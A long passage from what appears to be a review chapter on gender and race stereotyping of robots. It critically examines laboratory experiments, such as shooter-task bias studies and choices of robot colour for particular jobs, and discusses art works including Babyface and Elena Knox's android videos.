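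The conclusion goes further than the evidence, and the team acknowledges that nobody has tested it directly. Of the four feminine robots, only Nadine looked very human, scoring 96 on ABOT's scale of human likeness, while the other three scored below 50. The apparent effect of human likeness on feminine robots therefore depends heavily on a single android, which people might have judged suitable for teaching or childcare for some other reason.

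Grassini and Guidi (2026), working with Parlangeli, found a similar imbalance with new pictures. They used an image generator to create a masculine and a feminine robot that people rated as about equally old and equally humanlike. They told participants that the robot, called G01T, would have a stereotypically masculine personality (independent, decisive and self-confident) or a feminine one (gentle, helpful and aware of feelings), or told them nothing about its personality. The analysis covered 314 people.

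| Question | Masculine robot | Feminine robot |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability for male tasks, such as repairing a bike or performing surgery (1–7) | 4.78 | 4.29 |
| Suitability for female tasks, such as childcare or preparing meals (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.48 |

Only the difference on male tasks was statistically significant. Participants also thought the robot less suitable for male tasks when it had the feminine personality. Neither the robot's appearance nor its personality affected whether people would trust it, accept its help or like to interact with it, which agrees with Perugia and Lisy's review. People did not like or trust the robot more when its appearance and personality matched. They did find it slightly more human, but its average rating for this was still only about 2.5.

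People may prefer masculine robots for male tasks because they expect robots to be better at repairing a bike than at comforting a sick child. The male tasks in these experiments mostly involve machines and physical effort, while many of the female ones involve caring for people. This explanation is simpler than the other possible one, that people believe robots are male. It would also explain why Neuteboom and de Graaf's participants trusted a robot more with data than with feelings, whatever its gender.

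Grassini and Guidi acknowledge this weakness and suggest comparing female tasks that are mechanical with male ones that involve relationships. For example, researchers could ask about sewing a hem and coaching a boys' football team. If people still preferred masculine robots for coaching, and thought robots in general were better suited to coaching than to sewing, the idea that robots are male by default would be more convincing.

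The simpler explanation can't account for why participants rated the masculine robot above the feminine one at the same mechanical tasks. But the robots' bodies may have influenced these ratings. The masculine robot had broad shoulders and the feminine one had pink details, and someone might reasonably expect a broad-shouldered machine to be better at guarding a house.

### What participants actually saw

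An experimenter who gives a robot a female voice can't be sure that people will hear it as female. A manipulation check tests this, for example by asking participants how masculine or feminine the robot seemed. Seaborn and colleagues found that a third of the studies in their review had no such check. In Perugia and Lisy's smaller set, 13 of the 35 papers had none, and three more asked about the robot's gender but did not test the answers statistically.

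Experimenters can miss a real effect if they don't check which gender participants think the robot is. Suppose that people who see a robot as female rate its warmth at 5 out of 7 on average, and people who see it as male rate it at 4. An experimenter plays a male voice to 50 people and a female voice to another 50. Everyone in the first group thinks the robot is male. The female voice is low, so only 20 people in the second group think the robot is female, and the other 30 think it is male. The second group's average is then 4.4, and the gap between the groups is 0.4 instead of 1, which could easily fail to reach significance with so few people. The experimenter might conclude that a robot's gender doesn't affect how warm it seems, when in fact most of the second group didn't think the robot was female.

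A missing check can also make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose a robot's gender doesn't affect how warm it seems, but the "female" face has bigger eyes, which make any robot look friendlier. If participants see both faces as male but rate the one with bigger eyes half a point warmer, an experimenter who hasn't checked will report that people find female robots warmer. This could well happen. In a study that Rikmenspoel, Foppen and Guidi worked on, 120 people rated 80 robots, and both feminine features and baby-like faces were associated with higher warmth ratings.

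A check would expose the mistake in this example, because participants would say that neither robot looked female. The check would not be enough if the bigger eyes made the robot look both more female and more friendly. The experimenter would then have to vary the eyes and the other gender cues separately.

In some experiments, participants have not perceived a robot's gender as intended. In one by Powers and colleagues, 73 per cent of participants misjudged the gender of a robot with a muffled female voice. In another, participants rated the "female" version of a robot at 6.07 and the "male" version at 5.50 on a scale from 1 (masculine) to 7 (feminine). The difference was statistically significant, so the check on perceived gender counted as a success, but participants evidently saw both versions as feminine.

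The same problem affects Neuteboom and de Graaf's null result. In a pretest of their pictures with 12 people, Pepper with the blue tie scored 5.56 on a nine-point scale where 5 was the midpoint and higher scores meant more female. Their experiment therefore compared a clearly female robot with one that people saw as neutral or slightly female. It may have found no effect of gender partly because neither robot looked clearly male.

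Missing checks also weaken some of the findings that best fit the feminist case. Perugia and Lisy point to two experiments that suggest people penalise female robots for not being compliant. In one, 118 people watched a video in which Nao refused a morally dubious request from someone playing the game Battleship. Men liked the male robot when it refused firmly, but not the female one. In the other, children and adolescents found a female face on Furhat less likeable when it showed strong anger, and a male face more likeable. Neither team checked whether participants saw the robot as male or female, and the teams that found people donate more to female robots didn't check either.

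Experiments that did not check how participants perceived the robot's gender may still have correct findings. Of the 19 papers in the review with a statistical check, 15 found that the gender cues had worked as intended, and most people would probably understand that a robot called Alice with a woman's voice is female. Unchecked experiments are likely to be more reliable if they used clearly gendered voices and names than if they made subtle changes to a face. But researchers can check by asking participants one or two questions at the end of the experiment, so there is little excuse for not doing so.

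Seaborn and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring the perceived gender of a machine. Many researchers use a single scale from male to female, instead of separate scales like those in the ABOT survey. Seaborn and colleagues warn that researchers may also limit the answers they offer, and so misjudge whether people see a gender in the machine at all.

### From judging robots to treating women

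The evidence that people stereotype robots by gender comes mainly from studies that used pictures of robots. Two-thirds of the papers in Perugia and Lisy's review used a physical robot, but most of the significant effects on communion, agency and suitability for jobs came from the few that used images. In one experiment with a physical robot, Daniel Rea and colleagues had 39 people chat about hobbies, work or school with a Nao robot that was called "he" or "she". The researchers found little or no sign of gender stereotyping. People who have talked to a robot may rely less on stereotypes because they know more about it, but 39 people are too few to be confident of this.

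Most of these encounters were also short, whereas the feminist argument concerns machines that people live with for years. Researchers don't know whether people stereotype a robot less as they get to know it. Maike Paetzel and colleagues found that people's ratings of a robot's warmth and competence settled after two minutes and did not change over repeated meetings. This suggests that a first impression can last, but the study did not compare male and female robots.

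In 89 per cent of the experiments in the review, researchers tested only male or female versions of robots. The few attempts at a neutral robot have had mixed success. In one, people could not reliably tell the neutral face from the male one. Pairing a male voice with a female face, or the reverse, came closer to making a robot's gender unclear. Until researchers can reliably produce such robots, they can't say whether neutral designs would prevent stereotyping.

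The participants were not very varied either. Sixty per cent of the papers relied on young adults, probably mostly students. None reported any non-binary participants, and only 39 of the 3,902 people gave their gender as "other" or did not disclose it. Older people, who are supposed to be among the main users of care robots, might respond differently.

The largest gap in these experiments is that none measured how participants treated women after meeting a female robot. Researchers could give people a compliant female, male or neutral robot for several weeks and then observe how they behave towards a female colleague in an apparently unrelated task. This would be expensive, but it would test the main causal claim in the feminist case, that female robots harm women, much more directly than another set of ratings would.

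*Gendered Robots Can Change Children's Gender Stereotyping* describes an experiment on children's beliefs about people. Forty-five children aged six to eight watched videos of cartoon female robots. One group saw robots with jobs, interests and traits that people associate with men, such as working in construction. The other saw stereotypically feminine robots, such as a secretary. The researchers concluded that such robots can change how children stereotype men and women.

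If that is right, robots can influence beliefs about people as well as reflect them. But the children saw cartoons, and a cartoon of a human female construction worker might have had the same effect. A difference between the two groups alone also can't show whether the unconventional robots weakened the children's stereotypes or the conventional ones strengthened them. The feminist case needs evidence of strengthening, which would require a third group of children who saw no gendered robots.

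## Laboratory experiments on robot race

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on a robot's race than on its gender, and the results conflict. In some experiments, people respond to dark and light robots much as they respond to Black and white people, while in others a robot's colour makes no detectable difference. The experiments also measure very different things, from how quickly participants press a key to which robot they would choose for a hospital.

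### The shooter task

In 1999 New York police officers killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed immigrant from Guinea, apparently because they mistook his wallet for a gun. The psychologist Joshua Correll wondered whether they would have made the same mistake about a white man. The social psychologist Kumar Yogeeswaran tells this story in *Robots and Racism*, a podcast episode by Bartneck (2019). Correll and his colleagues designed a video game in which players have to decide very quickly whether to shoot. Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, describe each trial of a version with robots:

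1. A mark appears on the screen for half a second.
2. Between one and four empty scenes follow, each lasting half a second to a second, so the player can't predict when the target will appear.
3. A robot appears for 850 milliseconds, holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a remote control or a drinks can.
4. The player presses one key to shoot or another to hold fire.
5. The game shows the player for two seconds how they did.

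To measure bias, researchers have to consider the robot's colour and the object together. The reaction times below are invented averages, in milliseconds, for two imaginary players.

| Player | Dark robot, gun | Light robot, gun | Dark robot, harmless object | Light robot, harmless object | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 560 | 580 | 640 | 620 | 40 |
| Ben | 590 | 570 | 640 | 620 | 0 |

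Anna shoots an armed robot 20 milliseconds faster if it is dark, and takes 20 milliseconds longer to hold fire when an unarmed robot is dark. Adding these differences gives a bias score of 40. Ben is 20 milliseconds slower with dark robots, armed or unarmed, perhaps because he finds them harder to see. His differences cancel out, so his score is zero.

Addison and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 42 studies as evidence of this bias towards human targets. Both Black and white players showed it, so it may reflect familiarity with a stereotype of Black men as dangerous more than dislike of Black people.

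In *Robots and racism* (2018), Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues first applied the task to robots. They mixed photographs of men from Correll's game with photographs of Nao, recoloured to match the skin of an African and a white woman. American players showed the bias towards both the men and the robots. The team also asked a separate group what race the robots were. According to The Next Web (2018), only 11.3 per cent chose "Does not apply" for the dark robot and 7.5 per cent for the light one. Bartneck admitted to Ackerman that asking about a robot's race suggests it could have one. He considers the reaction times better evidence because nobody mentioned race during the game.

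In *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018) objected that participants had answered questions about Black and white Americans before they played. The questions could have brought racial stereotypes to mind and so influenced their responses, an effect called priming. The human targets could have had the same effect, since players might have carried their responses to Black men over to the dark robots.

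Addison and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with robots only, and asked about the robots' race after the game. The bias remained among the 106 players they analysed. The score, calculated from the published averages in the same way as Anna's, was about 6.5 milliseconds. Players took slightly longer to decide not to shoot unarmed dark robots, but they were no quicker to shoot armed ones and no more likely to shoot by mistake. This answers most of the objection, although players were apparently still asked for their own race in the questionnaire before the game.

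A delay of 6.5 milliseconds is about 1 per cent of the time players took to respond. It could still reveal an association that people would not admit to, which is what the task is designed to do. But it doesn't show that a customer would treat a dark robot worse than a light one.

The delay could also have a visual cause. The scoring accounts for players like Ben, who find all dark robots harder to see, but a drinks can might be particularly hard to recognise in a dark hand. Addison and colleagues suggest repeating the game with robots in colours such as blue and green. A dark blue robot would be especially useful because it would make the can just as hard to see without resembling human skin.

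### What happened when researchers added a brown robot

In their second experiment, Addison and colleagues added a brown robot, using the skin tone of an Indian woman. They also used two more models, InMoov and Robosapien, to test whether the bias was stronger towards more humanlike robots. Each of the 312 players saw one model in all three colours. The players rated the three models as about equally humanlike, so the researchers could not test whether humanlikeness affected the bias.

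This time the combined effect of colour and object was not statistically significant (p = 0.073), and the paper concludes that the new colour removed the bias "entirely". The published averages give these scores for dark robots compared with light ones.

| Colours in the game | Robot | Trials per player for each colour and object | Bias score (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, light | Nao | 32 | 6.5 |
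| Dark, brown, light | Nao | 10 | −2 |
| Dark, brown, light | InMoov | 10 | −10 |
| Dark, brown, light | Robosapien | 10 | 7 |

"Entirely" is too strong, because a footnote in the paper reports that players took significantly longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed Robosapien when it was dark than when it was light or brown. The bias for that robot was about as large as for Nao in the earlier experiment.

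The scores for Nao fell from 6.5 to −2, but this could be chance. Each player's averages in the second experiment came from only ten trials for each combination of colour and object, and reaction times vary a great deal between trials. The team also compared two experiments that differed in length and participants as well as in the presence of the brown robot, rather than randomly assigning people to play with or without it.

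If the change was real, Yogeeswaran suggests several explanations. Players may have compared the dark robot with the brown one, which changed what they associated with it. The brown robot may have brought conflicting stereotypes to mind, since Americans stereotype Mexicans as violent but tend not to stereotype Indians that way. Or seeing several colours may have made players pay less attention to groups.

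Players' answers about race fit the idea that adding a brown robot changed how they saw the dark one. In the experiment with two colours, 47 per cent of players called the dark robot Black. With three colours, 28 per cent did, and 22 per cent called it Latino. A stereotype about Black men would have less influence on players who did not see the robot as Black.

The evidence that variety itself reduces bias is weaker. When other researchers added Latino and Asian men to the original game, players were still biased against Black men. Companies therefore shouldn't assume that selling robots in more colours will reduce prejudice, even towards the robots. A better test would randomly assign people to see robots in two or three colours, with the same number of trials per colour for everyone.

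### Choosing a robot for a job

He, Zhang and Barfield (2026), in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, studied which robots people choose for different workplaces, a decision that a company or customer might make. The participants in Study 1 were 421 Americans, about a quarter of them Asian, a quarter Black, a quarter Latino and a quarter white. They saw pictures of a construction site, a hospital, a home tutoring session and a sports field, with no people in them. For each workplace, they chose one of six robots that differed only in colour. Four had skin tones based on photographs of people's faces, and the other two were silver and teal.

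The robots were computer illustrations at five levels of human likeness, ranging from an immobile, limbless machine to a figure with a full human outline. Each participant saw only one level.

| Workplace | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver | Teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction site | 8.8% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 19.0% | 23.0% | 29.5% |
| Hospital | 27.9% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 21.5% | 23.6% |
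| Home tutoring | 23.5% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 24.5% | 30.6% |
| Sports field | 8.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 24.5% | 24.2% |

Silver and teal together received between 45 and 55 per cent of the choices in each workplace, compared with the 33 per cent expected if people chose at random. Scientific American reports that they were the most popular colours for every job, but in the hospital people chose the light robot most often. Even so, the popularity of silver and teal suggests that customers would not mind if designers avoided skin tones, which makes Sparrow's proposal of blue or green robots look more practical.

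Among participants who chose a skin tone, the workplace made a large difference. The odds of choosing the light robot were 4.4 times as high for the hospital as for the construction site, and 5 times as high for tutoring. The odds of choosing the dark robot were 88 per cent lower for the hospital than for the construction site, and 74 per cent lower for tutoring. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the likelihood of choosing the light robot rose by less than the odds did. Its share of all choices roughly tripled, from about 9 per cent for the construction site to 28 per cent for the hospital.

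These choices only partly fit the stereotypes that Scientific American says they followed, which associate Latinos with manual labour, Asians with academic ability, Black people with athletics and white people with professional jobs. The researchers used brown to represent Latinos and medium to represent Asians, but participants preferred the dark robot to the brown one for construction and the light robot to the medium one for tutoring. Participants seem to have distinguished more between light and dark than between racial groups.

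Participants did not simply choose robots of their own colour. Black participants chose the dark robot 32 per cent of the time for construction but only 3 per cent for the hospital. White participants chose the light robot for the hospital 17 per cent of the time, less often than any other group, while Asian participants chose it 38 per cent of the time.

People may also associate colours with jobs for reasons unrelated to race. Hospitals use much white because it shows dirt, and builders may want a colour that hides it. If participants had been thinking mainly about race, one would expect colour to matter more when the robot looked like a person. He and colleagues found no significant effect of human likeness. They highlight a peak in the hospital, where about 42 per cent of participants who saw the middle level of human likeness chose the light robot. But only about 84 people saw each level,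 and the statistical models did not test whether the influence of the workplace changed with human likeness.

### How much did seeing a worker change the choice?

In Study 2, the researchers added a human worker to each picture and recruited 617 other people. Some workers fitted a stereotype: a Latino on the construction site, a white person in the hospital, an Asian tutor and a Black person on the sports field. Others did not, such as a white construction worker. Each participant saw two workers who fitted a stereotype and two who did not. The researchers counted a choice as a match if the robot's colour corresponded to the worker's race.

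The odds of a match were 5.93 times as high with stereotypical workers as with the others. Scientific American reported that participants in Study 2 were "nearly six times more likely than the first group" to choose a matching robot. This is wrong because the figure compares two sets of pictures within Study 2 and does not involve the first group. The article also treats odds as probabilities. The companion paper *Why That Robot?* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) reports that participants chose a matching robot 19.2 per cent of the time with stereotypical workers and 6.9 per cent with the others, so a match was a little under three times as likely.

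Even this difference probably has little to do with seeing the workers. In the hospital, the matching robot was light if the worker was white and brown if the worker was Latino. Participants in Study 1, whose picture showed no people, had already preferred the light robot to the brown one by 28 per cent to 8 per cent.

Based on the shares from Study 1, if participants ignored the workers completely, the expected match rate averaged over the four workplaces would be about 17 per cent for stereotypical workers and 8 per cent for the others. (The two papers differ on who appeared in two of the pictures, and the companion paper's version would make the second figure 7 per cent.) These rates are very close to the 19.2 and 6.9 per cent in Study 2, so the figure of 5.93 seems mostly to reflect which colours people already preferred for each job.

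The workers may still have influenced choices in particular workplaces. In the HRI paper, for example, participants chose more medium-toned robots after seeing an Asian tutor than after seeing a Black one. A fairer test would compare how often people chose one colour of robot in one workplace, such as the light robot in the hospital, with and without a white worker in the picture.

The paper's discussion also states that seeing workers reduced the choice of skin-toned robots by 91 to 95 per cent. The totals in the companion paper imply a much smaller drop, from about 50 to 46 per cent of choices.

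### The reasons people gave

Participants in both studies also explained their choices, and the companion paper analyses 4,146 of these explanations. The researchers developed five categories from a sample of 500 and used Google's Gemini, an AI model, to sort the full set. On 100 test explanations, Gemini's sorting matched the human coders' reconciled judgment 83 per cent of the time.

| Type of reason | Share of answers |
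|---|---|
| Practical, such as hiding dirt or being easy to see | 52.2% |
| Emotional, such as looking friendly or calming | 22.0% |
| Personal taste, or no reason | 14.5% |
| Suitable for a machine, such as looking like metal or having no race | 10.2% |
| Social identity, such as looking like a typical athlete | 1.2% |

Participants who chose darker robots for construction often said these robots would show less dirt, and one who chose a light robot for the hospital wrote "White color looks cleaner". Very few openly mentioned a racial stereotype, although one justified choosing a dark robot for the sports field by saying that most athletes are Black.

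He and colleagues suspect that many of the practical reasons are rationalisations: a stereotype influences the choice, and the person then thinks of a respectable reason for it. People do this sometimes, but someone who chose a brown robot only because it hides dirt would give the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that they are interpreting written explanations and did not measure participants' thoughts. They also cite product research suggesting that people associate dark colours with durability and light ones with cleanliness.

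They recommend that designers question requests for "practical" colours, which seems reasonable if it means asking for evidence. A builder who wants a brown robot because it hides dirt could test whether it does. High-visibility orange might be safer on a building site.

Participants' reasons for choosing robots close to their own skin colour also differed by race. White and Asian participants often said that such robots felt friendly or appealing, while Black participants gave practical reasons for 75 per cent of the dark robots they chose. The paper suggests that a racist culture has kept people from associating dark skin with warmth. A simpler explanation is that Black participants gave practical reasons more often in general, and that all groups gave mostly practical reasons for choosing darker robots.

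The answers provide better evidence that some people see a race in humanlike robots. The share of answers that favoured a neutral colour, for example because robots should not have human skin tones, rose from 2.5 per cent for the least humanlike robots to 10.6 per cent for the most humanlike. This comes fairly close to the open-ended test that Sparrow suggested, although showing people a row of robots in four skin tones is a strong hint to think about race.

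### Experiments that found little effect

*A Kind Apart* (Banks and Koban, 2022) concludes that human race and sex stereotypes apply only to a limited extent to a humanoid robot. Changing the robot's skin colour, or making it seem more like a man or a woman, had "scant influence" on how participants stereotyped it. They seemed to put the robot in a category of its own, as a "nonhuman agent". If people think of a robot mainly as a robot, they may infer little more about it from its colour.

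An experiment on faces is compatible with this idea. In *Perceptual discrimination in the face perception of robots is attenuated*, white participants learned to tell white human faces apart better than Black ones, and did worse still with robot faces. The paper suggests that people may treat robots as an outgroup, a group they do not belong to. But participants had seen far fewer robots than people, which alone could explain the result.

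Ogunyale and colleagues tested the effect of colour without mentioning racial stereotypes. They recruited 198 Americans online and showed them videos of a Darwin-Mini, a humanoid robot about 27 centimetres tall, making happy and angry gestures. Each participant saw either a black robot or a white one, named the emotion and rated its intensity from 1 to 5. The researchers chose this task because people often rely on stereotypes when someone's emotions are unclear.

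Participants recognised happiness in both robots about half the time. They recognised anger 64 per cent of the time in the black robot and 59 per cent in the white one, and rated its intensity at 4.17 and 4.01 respectively. Intensity ratings did not differ significantly between the robots for either emotion. Ogunyale and colleagues concluded that people who have not been primed with stereotypes judge robots by their behaviour.

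The experiment can't establish that. The small differences for anger fit the stereotype of angry Black people, and a larger study might have confirmed them or shown that they were due to chance. The paper also reports no manipulation check on whether participants saw either robot as having a race, and they may have seen the small black plastic robot only as a black object. Addison and colleagues later found the shooter bias without the earlier questions about race, so priming can't fully explain it.

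Differences in design could explain the experiments' conflicting results. Players of the shooter game saw dark and light robots in quick succession, and participants in Study 1 saw six colours side by side. Ogunyale's participants saw only one robot, so they had no reason to think about its colour. The recoloured Nao had human skin tones, unlike the Darwin-Mini. Players of the shooter game also had less than a second to respond and almost no information besides the robot's colour and the object it held, whereas a video of a moving robot gives people more to judge it by.

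A study that reports only averages could also miss a bias that some participants have. On Bartneck's podcast, the psychologist Friederike Eyssel describes showing white Americans a robot that looked either white or somewhat darker. On average, they thought both robots equally able to plan and feel. But participants who scored high on a measure of prejudice against African Americans rated the darker robot differently from those who scored low. Other researchers would need to repeat this result, because an effect that appears only after dividing participants into groups is more likely to be a fluke.

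Varying one of these features at a time would help. Researchers could, for instance, show some people one Nao, either dark or light, and others both versions, and ask everyone the same questions. If answers about the dark and light robots differed only among people who saw both, that would suggest the comparison had prompted the difference.

### From pictures to encounters

The anthropologist Lionel Obadia doubts that any of these results would hold outside the laboratory. He has observed people meeting robots in Europe and Asia and told Scientific American that race did not emerge as a significant factor. He also thinks that American ideas about race dominate the discussion, and that results from American participants may not apply elsewhere.

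Obadia is right that judging pictures is very different from meeting a robot. Most of the participants in these experiments never met one, and the previous section's experiments on gender also found less stereotyping with physical robots than with pictures. But if nearly all the robots people meet are white, an observer in the field can't see whether they would treat a dark one differently. People in a shop also couldn't notice a delay of 6.5 milliseconds, although a bias too small to notice there may not matter much to customers.

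Obadia's point about American categories is also good. Sparrow argues that a robot, like a person, could have one race in one country and another elsewhere. If so, Obadia's objection limits how far the American results apply but does not refute them.

Some evidence of group bias towards robots comes from outside the United States. In another experiment that Eyssel describes, Germans saw the same picture of a robot with either a German name and origin or a Turkish name and an origin at a university in Istanbul. They thought the "German" robot had more of a mind and was more capable and better designed. The robot's colour did not change, so the result doesn't show that people infer a robot's race from its colour. Participants may also have been judging Turkish engineering rather than the robot's ethnicity, though that could be a prejudice too.

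Bartneck, who led the first shooter experiment with robots, has doubts about how far to take the argument. "Not everything is about race," he told Scientific American, warning against sensationalism and adding that nobody cares about the colour of a washing machine. Reviewers had accused his own team of sensationalism in 2018. He told Ackerman that nine reviewers wrote about 6,000 words, mostly about terminology, on a paper of about 5,000, and that the conference organisers refused to let him hold a panel discussion. He fears such treatment discourages research on the subject. He said nobody questioned the paper's methods or statistics, although Ogunyale and colleagues soon questioned how it had prepared participants.

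Strait and colleagues counted comments about violence and sex under videos of Black and Asian androids, and those comments are a reason not to dismiss the subject altogether. Sparrow wants a comparison with ordinary objects, and Bartneck's washing machine suggests how the study of robots and jobs could include one. Researchers could ask people to choose colours for a hospital trolley and a cement mixer as well as for robots. Race would be a more likely cause if the pattern were much stronger for robots than for the objects, and strongest for the robots that looked most like people.

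Studying real encounters would take longer but would answer more of Obadia's objection. Sparrow recommends testing robots in the places where companies plan to use them, with participants of different races. A hospital could switch a reception robot's shell each week between light, dark and teal, and record how many visitors approach the robot, how long they talk to it and whether they follow its directions. Researchers could then repeat the study in countries with different racial categories, such as Brazil and Japan.

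## Performance and installation art as criticism of robot design

Artists have shown gendered and racialised machines in galleries, theatres and a shipping container. They mostly wanted to change how people see such machines rather than measure people's responses, as experimenters do. But some also publish in academic journals and present their work as a form of research, which raises the question of what others can learn from it.

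### Babyface

The choreographer Kate Ladenheim and the roboticist Amy LaViers made *Babyface*, a dance piece about similarities they see in how people treat women and machines. In the first version, a five-minute solo in New York, Ladenheim wore mechanical wings that she moved by pressing a small button in her hand. Ladenheim and LaViers (2021) describe a larger version that they took to an outdoor festival in Wellington, New Zealand, in early 2020.

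The piece ran for five days in a shipping container on the waterfront. Mirrored shards on the back wall formed two large wings. A dancer wearing another pair of wings performed every hour and improvised in between. She played a cyborg confined to a feminine ideal, whereas Haraway had hoped that mixing people with machines would loosen ideas about gender.

The dancer moved her wings by breathing, and visitors could move the wall in the same way. Ladenheim and LaViers chose breath because people can control it but usually breathe without thinking, so the wings would sometimes move without the dancer deciding to move them. The sensor had to suit bodies of different shapes:

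1. A patch of fabric, whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, sits against the dancer's ribs or the visitor's upper belly.
2. A small computer reads the pressure five times a second. About every 15 seconds, it updates the highest and lowest values it has recently recorded.
3. The dancer's wings open in proportion to where the current reading lies between those two values.
4. The wall flutters when a visitor's reading is in the top third of the range, which usually happens late in an in-breath, and goes still when the reading drops.

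If one visitor's readings run from 200 to 500 and a shallow breather's run from 300 to 360, the wall moves when the reading passes 400 for the first visitor and 340 for the second. With a fixed threshold of 400, the second visitor could never have moved it. Adjusting the threshold to each person's range also let a dancer keep her wings moving while she was bent sideways and her ribs barely expanded. A few visitors pulled their bellies in as they inhaled, so the wall moved when they breathed out.

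### From ideal pose to breakdown

The performance begins like a pep talk before a show. A recorded voice leads the dancer as she looks in the mirror, breathes, puts her hands behind her head and sways her hips. Then a hard dance beat starts, and she smiles through a rapid series of feminine poses, including a selfie, a prom photo, a pin-up and a goddess.

Her arms and head start to jerk. She jumps from side to side, faster and faster, as the music breaks up into screeches. The wings, which looked strong and machine-like during the poses, now flap awkwardly. She slaps herself hard on the behind, rolls about like a rag doll and looks to the audience for approval.

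A recorded girlish giggle snaps the dancer out of it. With a fixed smile, she mouths lines that Ladenheim and LaViers took from real "female" robots. One of them, "I'm happy to be a magic spectacle", comes from Sophia. In another, the speaker promises to be nice to anyone who is nice to her. Sophia delivered almost the same line on stage in Riyadh in 2017, as part of a joke about people's fear of AI. In *Babyface* the dancer mouths it while spreading her legs and wings, and these movements make it come across as submission. She ends up sprawled on the floor, then gets up and asks the audience to take her picture.

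### What visitors went through

About a hundred people tried the installation. An usher helped each of them put on the sensor and coached their breathing until the wall responded. Visitors could then explore the space or follow a recording that led them through "some choreography". Ladenheim and LaViers write in one place that about a third chose the choreography, and in another that about half did.

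Those who agreed heard a high-pitched, servile female voice. It began with easy requests, such as to put their hands on their hips and their feet apart. It told them they looked beautiful and asked whether they felt beautiful. By the end they stood with their hands behind their heads, swinging their hips to a pop beat, while the dancer beside them thrust hers. The voice then asked the onlookers to applaud this "magnificent angel" and take a photograph.

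Some participants, often men, found ways to follow the instructions without sticking out their hips. Others, often women, enjoyed the routine and added their own moves. Many became embarrassed, and a few seemed afraid. Onlookers often clapped happily, as if in on a joke, but sometimes the crowd grew uncomfortable. A few people always told the team they disapproved because they felt the piece treated the participant as a puppet. Afterwards, some participants told the usher about feelings such as power or embarrassment, while others asked how the machine worked.

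According to Ladenheim and LaViers, a routine that had looked like a fun disco party became creepy when a bystander performed it. Audiences expect a professional dancer to strike poses, so they may not notice what the poses require of her until they see an ordinary person struggle with them. The wall moved when visitors breathed, which gave them a feeling of control, while the voice told them what to do with the rest of their bodies.

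### Cuteness

Ladenheim and LaViers based the visitors' growing discomfort on the cultural theorist Sianne Ngai's account of cuteness. They quote Ngai as writing that cuteness reveals feelings "ranging from tenderness to aggression" towards commodities that seem subordinate and unthreatening. For example, someone might want to cuddle a soft toy and also to squeeze it hard. On this account, people can sexualise a cute thing and still find it harmless, and Ladenheim and LaViers think feminine robots such as Sophia and Pepper can have the same appeal.

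The guided choreography puts visitors in the position of the cute object. The voice flatters them and makes one innocent-sounding request after another, until they find themselves on sexual display.

Cuteness adds to the feminist argument about servants because it could explain why people feel affection for a machine while degrading it, as some YouTube commenters did with the android Yangyang. But cuteness is not especially feminine. Paro, a furry robot seal used in care homes, is cute without resembling a woman. To find out whether cuteness makes people treat feminine robots worse, researchers would have to compare a cute feminine robot with a plainer one with the same gender cues.

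### Elena Knox and the android hostess

In 2013, Elena Knox, an Australian artist based in Tokyo, made six artworks at a robotics laboratory in Sydney with Geminoid-F, a seated female android from Ishiguro's laboratory. Knox (2017) analyses one of them, a six-minute video called *Radical Hospitality*. The android sits in uniform in front of a series of open doors while something like a national anthem plays. It swings out its right arm and says "Welcome". Occasionally it says "I'm sorry, we're full" instead. Knox wrote the lines, spoke them herself and operated the android from a computer. The first gallery to show the video projected it just inside the entrance, so that a larger-than-life android admitted or refused each visitor.

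Knox centred the work on the android's jerky arm movement, which she compared to a car park barrier. A human hostess can make her welcome look natural, but the android's is obviously programmed. Knox wants viewers to question whether a smiling woman at an entrance is simply being friendly. In her view, the hostess makes other people's decisions about who may come in seem pleasant.

At a conference, someone objected that people could just ignore the android or overpower it. Knox replied that people follow a hostess's directions at airports because they know disobeying has consequences, even though she won't be the one to impose them. This adds to the complaint that female robots are servile, since a robot receptionist may also exercise power for an institution, and a gentle feminine manner could make people less likely to question it.

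Simultan's *Comfortable and Alive* describes another of the six works, in which the android leads the viewer through a hypnosis session to new-age music. Here too, the android uses a soothing manner to take control.

Knox also develops Robertson's comparison of androids' "degrees of freedom", the number of independent ways each can move. Geminoid-F has 12, while Ishiguro's double of himself has 50. Both writers see this difference as a symbol of a society that gives individual men more freedom than women, whom it treats as a type. Knox's article gives figures for several other androids.

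| Android | Appearance | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Geminoid HI-2 | Ishiguro | 50 |
| Repliee Q2 | Young woman | 42 |
| Otonaroid | Woman | 40 |
| Erica | Young woman | 19 |
| Geminoid HI-4 | Ishiguro | 16 |
| Geminoid-F | Young woman | 12 |

HI-2 has 50 movements and Geminoid-F has 12, partly because Geminoid-F was built more cheaply. Knox reports that Geminoid-F's makers said they had limited its movements to cut costs, and that a cheaper, lighter android Ishiguro built of himself had only 16. She is right that no female android on the list matches HI-2, but the numbers are better as a metaphor than as evidence that engineers restrict androids because they are female.

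Knox's count of the androids' appearances is stronger evidence. Of the roughly 20 she lists from this family, at least 14 looked like young women. Two of the three male ones were exact copies of professors. The third, a "brother" for Geminoid-F, had the same face with a shorter wig, a blue tie and reshaped padding. She also quotes Ishiguro telling an interviewer that "basically we want to see beautiful women, right?" This is only one remark, but in it the field's best-known android builder states a motive that critics usually have to infer from the robots.

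Knox also objects to how engineers use experiments on stereotypes. The Singapore study in which people preferred a male security robot recommended that designers narrow their choices by focusing on gender stereotypes. She argues that researchers who set out to confirm a stereotype end up calling it helpful. Her objection doesn't depend on whether the preference is real, since even a real preference can be a bad reason to build a robot a certain way.

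In a later lecture in Linz, recorded by the Austrian broadcaster dorftv, Knox described having a female robot search the internet for the woman it was modelled on, an entertainer famous for mental arithmetic. Knox had planned for the robot to perform similar calculations, but the first three pages of results were about the woman's body, clothes and sexual abilities, so she had the robot recite those instead. The example shows that a robot can acquire a sexist picture of women from its data even if no designer intends it.

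### Stephanie Dinkins and Bina48

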